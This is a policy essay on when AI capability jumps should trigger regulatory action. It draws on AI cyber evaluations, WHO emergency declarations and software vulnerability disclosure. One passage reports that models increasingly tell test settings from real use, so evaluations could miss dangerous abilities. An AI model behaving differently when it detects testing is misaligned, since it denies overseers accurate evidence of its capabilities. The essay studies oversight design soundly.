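# How a capability jump in a single AI model should trigger regulatory action

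## What a capability jump is and what a supervisor can do about it

A capability jump is a gain in a specific ability by one artificial intelligence (AI) model, well beyond what the trend in earlier models led people to expect. Some abilities are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. An authority therefore has to decide quickly, with little evidence, whether and how to respond. It can raise a false alarm, which is an official response to a danger that was absent or much smaller than thought, or make a late response, after the harm it could have prevented.

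*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is more concerned about waiting. It cites tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence served to delay regulation, and argues that the earliest AI rules should be ones that produce evidence. A supervisor can also handle the dilemma by setting a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that starts a stated official action once it is met.

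The models in question are frontier models, a term *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses for the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computation to build and can power many different applications. Release means making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. It covers both paid access through the developer's servers and publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

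A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. "The Last Ones", a test that recurs in the events of 2026, is a simulated attack on a corporate network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Scores depend on the set-up. AISI found that letting a model use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%.

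### Three things people call a jump

In the most literal sense, a capability jump is a break from the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a break by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. Breaks of more than about ten years are rare in any technology. AI models improve much faster, so months are a more useful unit for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

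The trend line is the weak point, because it is an estimate that can change. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, so the same new model would look like a bigger jump against the older line. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Both patterns have occurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the arrival in 2024 of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, coincided with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast, on three of four measures. By contrast, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview,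 was back near the company's old trend line, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*.

Formal statistics can settle such questions, but slowly. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well models choose research experiments, uses a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data much better than one. The study found a clear break in December 2025, when the doubling time of one measure fell from 14 months to 3. But it only tests dates with at least three models on each side, so it cannot place a break at the newest model, which is the one a supervisor has to decide about.

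Some researchers doubt that large jumps in capability will happen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that capability makes no large discontinuous jumps as long as computation and research effort grow continuously. But a regulator usually sees a company's releases and not these inputs, so a company that suddenly spent ten times as much on them could surprise everyone outside it without contradicting the assumption.

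People also say "jump" when a model crosses a fixed threshold. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. Laws and company policies use such thresholds, along with others based on the amount of computation used in training. A model can cross a threshold through ordinary progress, or remain well below it even after a surprisingly large gain. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, it found the model's skill at AI research on the expected trendline, but had to make a close call on chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, and described this as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise governments to keep the ability to replace the metric as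 well as the number.

The last meaning of a capability jump is that a model gains a new practical use even though its underlying scores rose smoothly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent probability of completing each one. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, at 95% about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. Real steps are not equally hard, but test results show a similar pattern. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model. It achieved a complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model achieved none.

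Chess has a longer record. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that engines gained a steady 50 rating points a year, and that a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. The standard rating formula gives a smaller reversal for a 500-point gain, with the grandmaster's share of the available points falling from about 81% to 19%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* confirms that ratings rose regularly, and the largest break it notes from 1984 to 2018 was worth four years of progress.

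Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities, on which language models perform at random until they reach a certain size and then do far better. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the sudden improvement may be an artifact of the chosen metric, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a benchmark reports only whether a hidden score exceeds a cut-off, the reported result can jump from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score rises smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence on both sides. Jumps survived smoother metrics in work by Du and colleagues, but a study of several thousand models by Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

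The mirage argument is useful to a supervisor mostly for forecasting, and it gives no reason to expect less harm. An intruder who needs all 32 steps gains little from completing 22, so the pass-or-fail score tracks damage, but the smooth score, which counts the steps completed, gives earlier warning. At a budget of 10 million tokens, AISI saw the average number of steps completed on the same range rise from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026, before any model had finished it. Anyone watching that number had well over a year's warning that a full takeover was coming, though it did not show which month.

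### Two kinds of supervisor, and the steps open to them

A supervisor is a public authority with continuing oversight of firms. Some supervisors oversee AI developers and can act on the model itself, by asking for test results or restricting its release, but in most places these powers are new or missing. Bengio and colleagues describe most AI risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write it into law. Other supervisors oversee firms exposed to AI, such as banks and power companies. A banking supervisor usually has no power over a model that its banks did not build, but it can press the banks to repair their systems before someone uses the model to attack them. It also already has examiners and legal powers. Bommasani and colleagues note more generally that existing authorities may be able to deal with some AI risks without AI-specific powers.

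AISI fits neither description. It tests models and works with bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses.

The possible actions run from mild to severe:

| Action | What the authority does | Who can usually take it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Requests test results, incident records or plans | Either kind of supervisor | Staff time |
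| Warn | Tells firms or the public about a danger and what to do | Either kind | Needless precautions, and less attention to the next warning |
| Test | Runs its own capability evaluation | Developers' supervisor or a testing body | Delay, if the test comes before release |
| Limit access | Restricts who may use the model, or for what | Developers' supervisor | Lost use, including by defenders |
| Suspend | Halts availability for a time | Developers' supervisor with legal powers | Broken services and lost revenue |
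| Withdraw | Ends availability for good | Developers' supervisor with legal powers | The same losses, permanently |

A test can also reduce concern about a model. When the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. The most severe measures in the table, orders to suspend or withdraw a model, cannot recall copies that people have downloaded after a developer publishes the weights.

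### How likely must the danger be?

Doctors have a worked-out answer to a very similar question, since they often have to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to a model by Pauker and Kassirer. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the net benefit of acting on a real danger, and C the net cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing when

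p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + B).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the same rule in different notation. If C is 1 and B is 9, the authority should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

B is the difference that acting makes, not the size of the danger. If attackers already have a copy of the weights, B may be close to zero for suspending the official service, however dangerous the model is. Almost no probability would then be high enough to justify the suspension.

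The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the ratio of B to C from the probability at which someone acts. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk implicitly judges a missed disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same reasoning, an official who will not act until danger is more likely than not implicitly judges B to be no larger than C, which few officials would defend openly. Rousson and Zumbrunn stress that the ratio is subjective and varies between clinicians. With AI, it also varies because the developer and its customers bear most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a late response. The two sides can therefore disagree about what to do even when they agree about every test result.

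Less disruptive steps are justified earlier because they have a smaller C. In an invented case, suspending a model has C = 1 and B = 9, as above, while issuing a warning has C = 0.1 and B = 3. The warning is worth issuing above a probability of 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. Having the warning available also raises the threshold for suspension to about 13%, because suspension must now be better than a warning, not just better than doing nothing. So the authority should do nothing below 3%, warn between 3% and 13%, and suspend above 13%.

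Reversibility has a similar effect. If C is 1 for a mistaken ten-week suspension, but a re-test allows it to be lifted after one week, C falls to about 0.1. Provided the short suspension still averts the harm, the threshold drops from 10% to roughly 1%. However, the formula treats each alarm separately, while firms that have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next one, which makes the true C of a warning higher than it looks.

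### What a positive test is worth, and when to wait for another

The rule requires a probability, and a test result alone does not provide one. In another invented example, developers release 20 frontier models a year, 2 of them dangerous. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. In an average year it flags 1.8 dangerous models (90% of 2) and 1.8 harmless ones (10% of 18), so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous even though the test is 90% accurate.

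Fifty per cent is still far above the 10% threshold, so acting on every flag is right. With C = 1 and B = 9, doing so brings a net benefit of 14.4 a year, while acting on all 20 releases, or on none, would bring exactly zero. If only one release in a hundred were dangerous, a model flagged by the same test would be dangerous only about 8% of the time, and suspending it would do more harm than good on average. Rousson and Zumbrunn show with medical data that an accurate test can have poor net benefit. The base rate matters as much as the test, and for dangerous AI models nobody knows it well. The catch rate is also uncertain, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so an evaluation could miss dangerous abilities.

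All of this assumes that the authority must decide now. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original threshold model was for cases where no further diagnostic information is available. Often another test is available, and the authority must decide whether it is worth the delay.

A second test can be worth nothing, even when it is free and instant, if its result cannot change the decision. The flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a second, independent test of the same quality comes back clean, that probability falls to 10%, which is exactly the threshold for acting, so the authority still has no reason to prefer standing down to acting.

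If the starting probability is 20% instead, testing first becomes the better choice. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. Testing first and acting only on a positive result gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 9 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.54, because it avoids most of the false alarms. But if the danger is real, harm may build up while the test runs. If the delay loses a third of B, the two options are equally good. If it loses more, the authority should act at once.

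A temporary limit on access can give the supervisor time to test the model. Suppose holding the model back during the test causes a loss of 0.1 and preserves all of B. The value is then 1.44, which is higher than the value of acting at once. It is also higher than the value of waiting with the model freely available, if waiting that way would forfeit more than about 6% of the benefit.

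## Pandemic alerts, 2005 to 2026

Public health officials have long had to act early on thin evidence, and the International Health Regulations give them a worldwide legal procedure for doing so. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, runs the procedure. Its member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and they bind 197 states. Under Article 2, their aim is to control the spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade", so the drafters considered false alarms as well as late responses.

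### From a local report to a worldwide alert

A country must assess any urgent health event on its territory within 48 hours, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Its officials use a decision instrument, Annex 2 of the Regulations, which consists of four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
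- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to at least two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Risk assessment*. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* also requires notification of a single unexpected case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, a country with fewer than two yes answers does not have to notify WHO, but it should reassess when it learns more.

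This is a trigger in the full sense, and the drafters could set its threshold low because a notification does little harm. WHO generally may not share the information with other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are likely to fail. Under the rule for acting under uncertainty, a step that does so little harm is worth taking even when the danger is improbable.

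Because a government may still prefer to keep quiet, the Regulations let WHO pick up reports from other sources, such as journalists or doctors, and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

The threshold for the public alarm is higher. WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision.

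The Director-General issues temporary recommendations with a declaration, such as screening departing travellers. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they cannot continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. They must be no more restrictive than any reasonable alternative that would protect people equally well. The recommendations are not binding. Countries may impose stricter measures if they can give a scientific reason, and WHO cannot punish a country that gives a poor one.

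### Alarms that came too easily, too late or to no effect

The table shows how long WHO took to declare six emergencies, counted from the first laboratory confirmation or the first notice to reach WHO.

| Emergency | Clock starts | Declaration | Gap | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 15 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 10 days | Agreed |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | Agreed |
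| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Divided at first, agreed a week later |
| Mpox, 2022 | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | 9 members against, 6 in favour |
| Mpox, 2024 | September 2023 | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months | Agreed |
| Ebola, Central Africa | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | Met afterwards and agreed |

The H1N1 declaration was quick, but WHO's separate six-phase scale for pandemic influenza caused problems. The top phases were defined by geography. Phase 6 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two of WHO's world regions, however mild the illness. WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June 2009. Some governments had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine at phase 6, so a measure of spread triggered purchases that made most sense for a severe disease. France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million.

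Critics in the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suspected that vaccine makers had influenced the organization. The official review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of such influence. It faulted WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret, which fed the suspicion. WHO stopped using its six pandemic phases in 2013.

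H1N1 seems less clearly a false alarm now than it did in 2010, when laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, about fifteen times as many.

WHO made the opposite mistake with Ebola in 2014. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières described it as out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. In 2015 an independent panel under Barbara Stocking concluded that the delay was unjustifiable and proposed an intermediate alert that WHO could issue before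 it was sure of a full emergency. The officials' worry had some basis, though. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not asked for.

WHO's Emergency Committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, partly because there was no lower level of alert, and the committee asked WHO to consider creating an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

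The weeks that followed mattered more than that one. The declaration was the highest alarm available under international law at the time, as WHO's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile* notes, yet many governments waited to see what would happen. The panel called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force in the Regulations. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024) examined how national emergency laws use "pandemic" and the formal emergency term, and considered whether the informal word had done more to prompt governments to act. Either way, a declaration of this kind is a weak trigger, because it starts WHO's own procedures but each government's response depends on its laws, its plans and its willingness to act.

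The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, showed that the WHO director-general makes the final decision on declaring an emergency. In July, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, nine committee members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first director-general to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. By May 2023, when he ended it, about 140 people had died among some 87,000 confirmed cases. A different strain spread in Central Africa from 2023. The Express Tribune's *WHO declares mpox a global emergency* (2024) reports that this time the committee advised a declaration and Tedros accepted. The second emergency lasted until September 2025.

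### The 2024 amendments and the Ebola declaration of 2026

WHO's members agreed on changes to the Regulations in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. After two expert bodies had asked for an alert level below the full emergency, governments considered an "early action alert" and rejected it. They added a level at the top instead. The amended English text, available in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a Dutch government publication, defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international emergency from a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

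- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and coordinated action by whole governments and societies.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act on a forecast. The definition covers strain on hospitals and economies as well as geographic spread, which fixes the fault in the H1N1 phases. The Stocking panel had wanted a way to warn earlier with less certainty, but the new level doesn't provide one.

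Other amendments require each country to name a national authority to carry out the Regulations, and require WHO to do more to help countries get vaccines and medicines. Countries also set up a committee, with no enforcement powers, to help each other comply. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the package, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve it first. Any future declaration of a pandemic emergency would therefore use a category that some large countries have not accepted.

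WHO first applied the new test in May 2026. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) announced an outbreak after laboratories found Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples, according to a WHO situation report. Tedros declared an international emergency two days later. His statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026), cited 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province, plus two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the case counts showed. WHO later corrected the statement because a case it had included in Kinshasa tested negative, but the decision did not depend on that case.

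Tedros declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee. Anderson (2026), in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*, reports that no Director-General had done this before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. It also agreed that this was not a pandemic emergency. In August, it accompanied that judgement with "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth in the DRC, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

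So WHO took two days, compared with 138 in 2014, and the epidemic still became very large. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Much of the delay came before those two days. Anderson reports that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The region's usual test was designed for the more common Zaire virus and missed this one. The only laboratory in the country that could identify Bundibugyo was 1,700 kilometres away, and the province was at war. Once officials had raised the alarm, they also had no licensed vaccine or treatment to give people. A faster decision helps only if someone can detect the danger in time and respond effectively.

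### The cost of reporting first

Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it the next day. Within hours Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States followed with their own restrictions. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The scientist Tulio de Oliveira, who had led the work, warned that losing flights could cut off laboratory supplies researchers needed to study the variant.

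The bans achieved little, because the variant had already left the region. Dutch officials soon found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Britain removed all the countries from its restricted list on 15 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in Britain.

The same dispute arose in 2026 over Ebola. On 17 May WHO advised that no country should close its borders, and its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry. The United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates nevertheless barred travellers from Uganda, the DRC and South Sudan. The US ban was in place by 20 May, when Uganda had two confirmed cases. By mid-June Uganda had 19, almost all in people who had crossed from the DRC. BSS's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) quotes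 Diana Atwine, a senior Ugandan health official, who wrote that "blanket restrictions undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". According to allAfrica's *Uganda: WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), Tedros said in Kampala that the restrictions hurt the economy and did little against the disease.

A little algebra shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a country that reports an outbreak receives help worth H and suffers travel bans that cost it L. If it stays silent, others find out anyway with probability r, and it then suffers the bans plus a penalty P for concealment. Reporting is worth H − L, while silence is worth −r × (L + P), so a selfish government reports only when

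H + r × P > (1 − r) × L.

With invented values of 20 for the help, 100 for the cost of the bans and no penalty, the government reports only if it thinks the chance that others will discover the outbreak is above 80%. Halving the cost of the bans lowers this threshold to 60%. Keeping the bans unchanged and adding a penalty of 50 lowers it to about 53%. The calculation leaves out governments' concern for their reputations and the harm that a hidden outbreak does at home, which is often the best reason to report.

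There is less evidence that bans deter reporting than the argument implies. South Africa could have expected restrictions in 2021 but still reported within days, and Uganda reported openly in 2026. However, governments that chose to stay silent would be hard to identify afterwards, so the known cases lean towards governments that reported.

WHO also overstates its case against restrictions. In its May statement, it said that border closures had no basis in science and pushed people towards unmonitored crossings. The second point is serious. But Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that travel restrictions around Wuhan had cut the number of COVID-19 cases reaching other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. Such measures can delay a disease by some weeks if they come before it has spread. And in October 2026 Uganda itself, by then free of Ebola, barred people who had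 been in the DRC from passing through, after two travellers who had transited Uganda tested positive in Nigeria and Kenya (Xinhua, *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting*, 2026). A government under pressure to protect its own people will sometimes restrict travel whatever WHO advises, so a reporting system has to work even when that happens. One way to do this would be to compensate the country that reports.

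### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble South Africa in that they usually learn of a danger first and can expect restrictions if they report it. In 2026 they could see how the US government treated Anthropic after it disclosed its model's abilities. The two-stage design of the Regulations suits this problem well. A developer could be required to report confidentially on modest evidence, while a public alarm or a restriction would need stronger evidence. Recommendations that expire would also suit a field in which test results go out of date within months. The missed Ebola cases have a close parallel in AI too, since an evaluation for software attacks would not detect an unexpected skill in biology.

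The largest difference between a virus and an AI model is that a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can suspend it for everyone within minutes and restore it after a re-test. No health minister has ever had a measure that complete or that easy to reverse, so by the reasoning about B and C, a suspension is justified on weaker evidence than a border closure. This holds only while the developer controls every copy. Once the weights are public or stolen, people can copy the model faster than any virus spreads, and there is no equivalent of screening passengers at an airport.

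Restricting a model, unlike containing a virus, also takes away something useful. A bank may want to use the same model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. Suspending the model could leave defenders worse off, especially if attackers have another one that is nearly as good.

Countries and AI developers also have different motives for reporting. A country that announces an outbreak may gain some aid but stands to lose trade and tourism, so WHO can usually take the announcement as sincere. A developer can benefit from announcing that its model is too dangerous for general release, because this advertises the model's capability to customers and investors and may encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. It can also benefit from staying silent, which avoids delays and keeps its plans from competitors. A supervisor therefore has to expect both exaggerated and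 missing reports, and needs its own tests to detect both.

Those tests are harder to arrange than a second laboratory's analysis of a virus. Dutch scientists could find Omicron in samples they already had, without South Africa's permission. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Otherwise, they depend on leaks or on employees who come forward. In the reporting formula, r is therefore low before release, which makes silence more attractive to a developer than it usually is to a government with an outbreak.

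## Warnings about software flaws, 1988 to 2026

Security agencies and software makers issue warnings far more often than WHO does, so they have had more practice at deciding which dangers deserve one. These warnings go back to November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread through flaws in Unix programs and disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, where people could report flaws and get help with attacks.

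### From a private report to a public warning

Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker of the software first, in private. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, known as a patch. It then publishes the patch with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and the steps users should take. The flaw also gets a number in a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Until publication, the finder and the maker keep the details secret under an embargo. Security researchers call this procedure coordinated disclosure.

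A maker told privately of a flaw can leave it unfixed, so finders set a deadline after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's own and other companies' software, settled on 90 days in 2014, which became the usual deadline. Project Zero allows only 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. In the formula for when a government reports an outbreak, r was the chance that others find out anyway. A disclosure deadline raises r close to 1 on a date the maker knows in advance.

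Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old version of the program with the new one to work out what was wrong. Anyone who has not installed the patch may then be in more danger than before it was released. Makers publish anyway, because users cannot install a secret patch and somebody else may find the flaw. The risk is greater for open-source projects, whose developers often write the fix in public days before users can install it.

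### Three ways to pick the urgent flaws

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), put the share at less than 4%. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts it at about 6%. CIO Dive reports that the security firm VulnCheck found less than 1% for 2025 alone. An organisation that treated every flaw as an emergency would spend nearly all of its effort on flaws that attackers do not use.

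One way to choose among flaws is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, using facts such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much control a successful attack gives. It does not measure how likely an attack is, so the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The remaining option is to wait for proof that attackers have used a flaw. CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since November 2021, and adds a flaw within 24 hours of learning of reliable evidence that it has been exploited, provided that the flaw has a CVE number and a clear remedy.

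Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the two scores on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They imagined an organisation that had time to examine only 5% of the flaws (1,919) and decided whether to examine each one 30 days after its publication. CISA added 40 of the flaws to its catalogue over the following 180 days. Selecting by CVSS caught 5 of these and selecting by EPSS caught 16, while a random selection would have caught about 2. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, which is too few to show which score is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection.

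CVSS does poorly partly because it cannot tell the worst flaws apart. So many scored exactly 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, which favoured earlier publication, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the best possible tie-break would have caught only 9 flaws that ended up in the catalogue. EPSS did better, but only 16 of its 1,919 choices ended up there, so examining them all makes sense only if catching a real danger is worth at least 119 times the cost of a needless check. That may well be true for a bank's payment system, but it is less obvious for an office printer.

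The test also leaves out the fastest attacks. CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30, so an organisation that waited a month for better scores would have been late for about 70% of the flaws that CISA listed over the whole period. Cyentia reports much better results for EPSS. At a cut-off of 10%, it covers 80% of exploited flaws, and half of its flags are correct. This is probably because Cyentia also counts attacks on old flaws, and it is easier to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw than that they will start. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than a fifth of exploited flaws had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before CISA listed them.

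CISA's catalogue has almost no false alarms because every entry rests on a real attack, but this also means that every entry comes too late for the first victims. The catalogue is also incomplete. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had added only 12 of them to its catalogue. CISA's catalogue had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. VulnCheck's wider list had 4,599 flaws, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

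Estimates of how fast attackers move differ widely. In 2021 CISA said that attackers used half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, while Cyentia puts the halfway point at about 139 days. Garrity found that 23% of the flaws VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. Most were probably zero-days, which attackers can use before the maker has a fix. Defenders are slow by any of these measures. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, and CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

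### Federal directives and the Log4Shell emergency

Section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code lets CISA issue two kinds of order as well as advice. Binding operational directives set lasting rules for security practice. Emergency directives can require "any lawful action" to protect a system against a known or reasonably suspected threat. Both bind federal civilian agencies but not private companies, and both exempt national security systems and some military and intelligence systems.

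Under *BOD 22-01*, each flaw that CISA added to the catalogue triggered a deadline for agencies to fix it. They had two weeks, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten either period in a grave case. The directive allowed no waivers, so an agency that could not patch a system in time had to take it off the network. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out that there was no penalty for missing a deadline.

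The directive faced its hardest test about a month after it was issued, when a flaw emerged in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products. The flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to record a certain piece of text. Most of the dates below come from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. Vumetric's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th* (2021) gives the catalogue deadline.

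| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| 29 November | Apache starts reviewing code for a fix, in public |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds the fix to its public code and prepares a test version, without an advisory |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posts about the flaw; reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
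| 10 December | Apache releases the patch early; the flaw gets a CVSS score of 10; CISA adds it to the catalogue with a deadline of 24 December |
| 14 December | Cloudflare, an internet services company, sees 400 attempted attacks a second; Apache patches a second flaw |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency directive with a deadline of 23 December |
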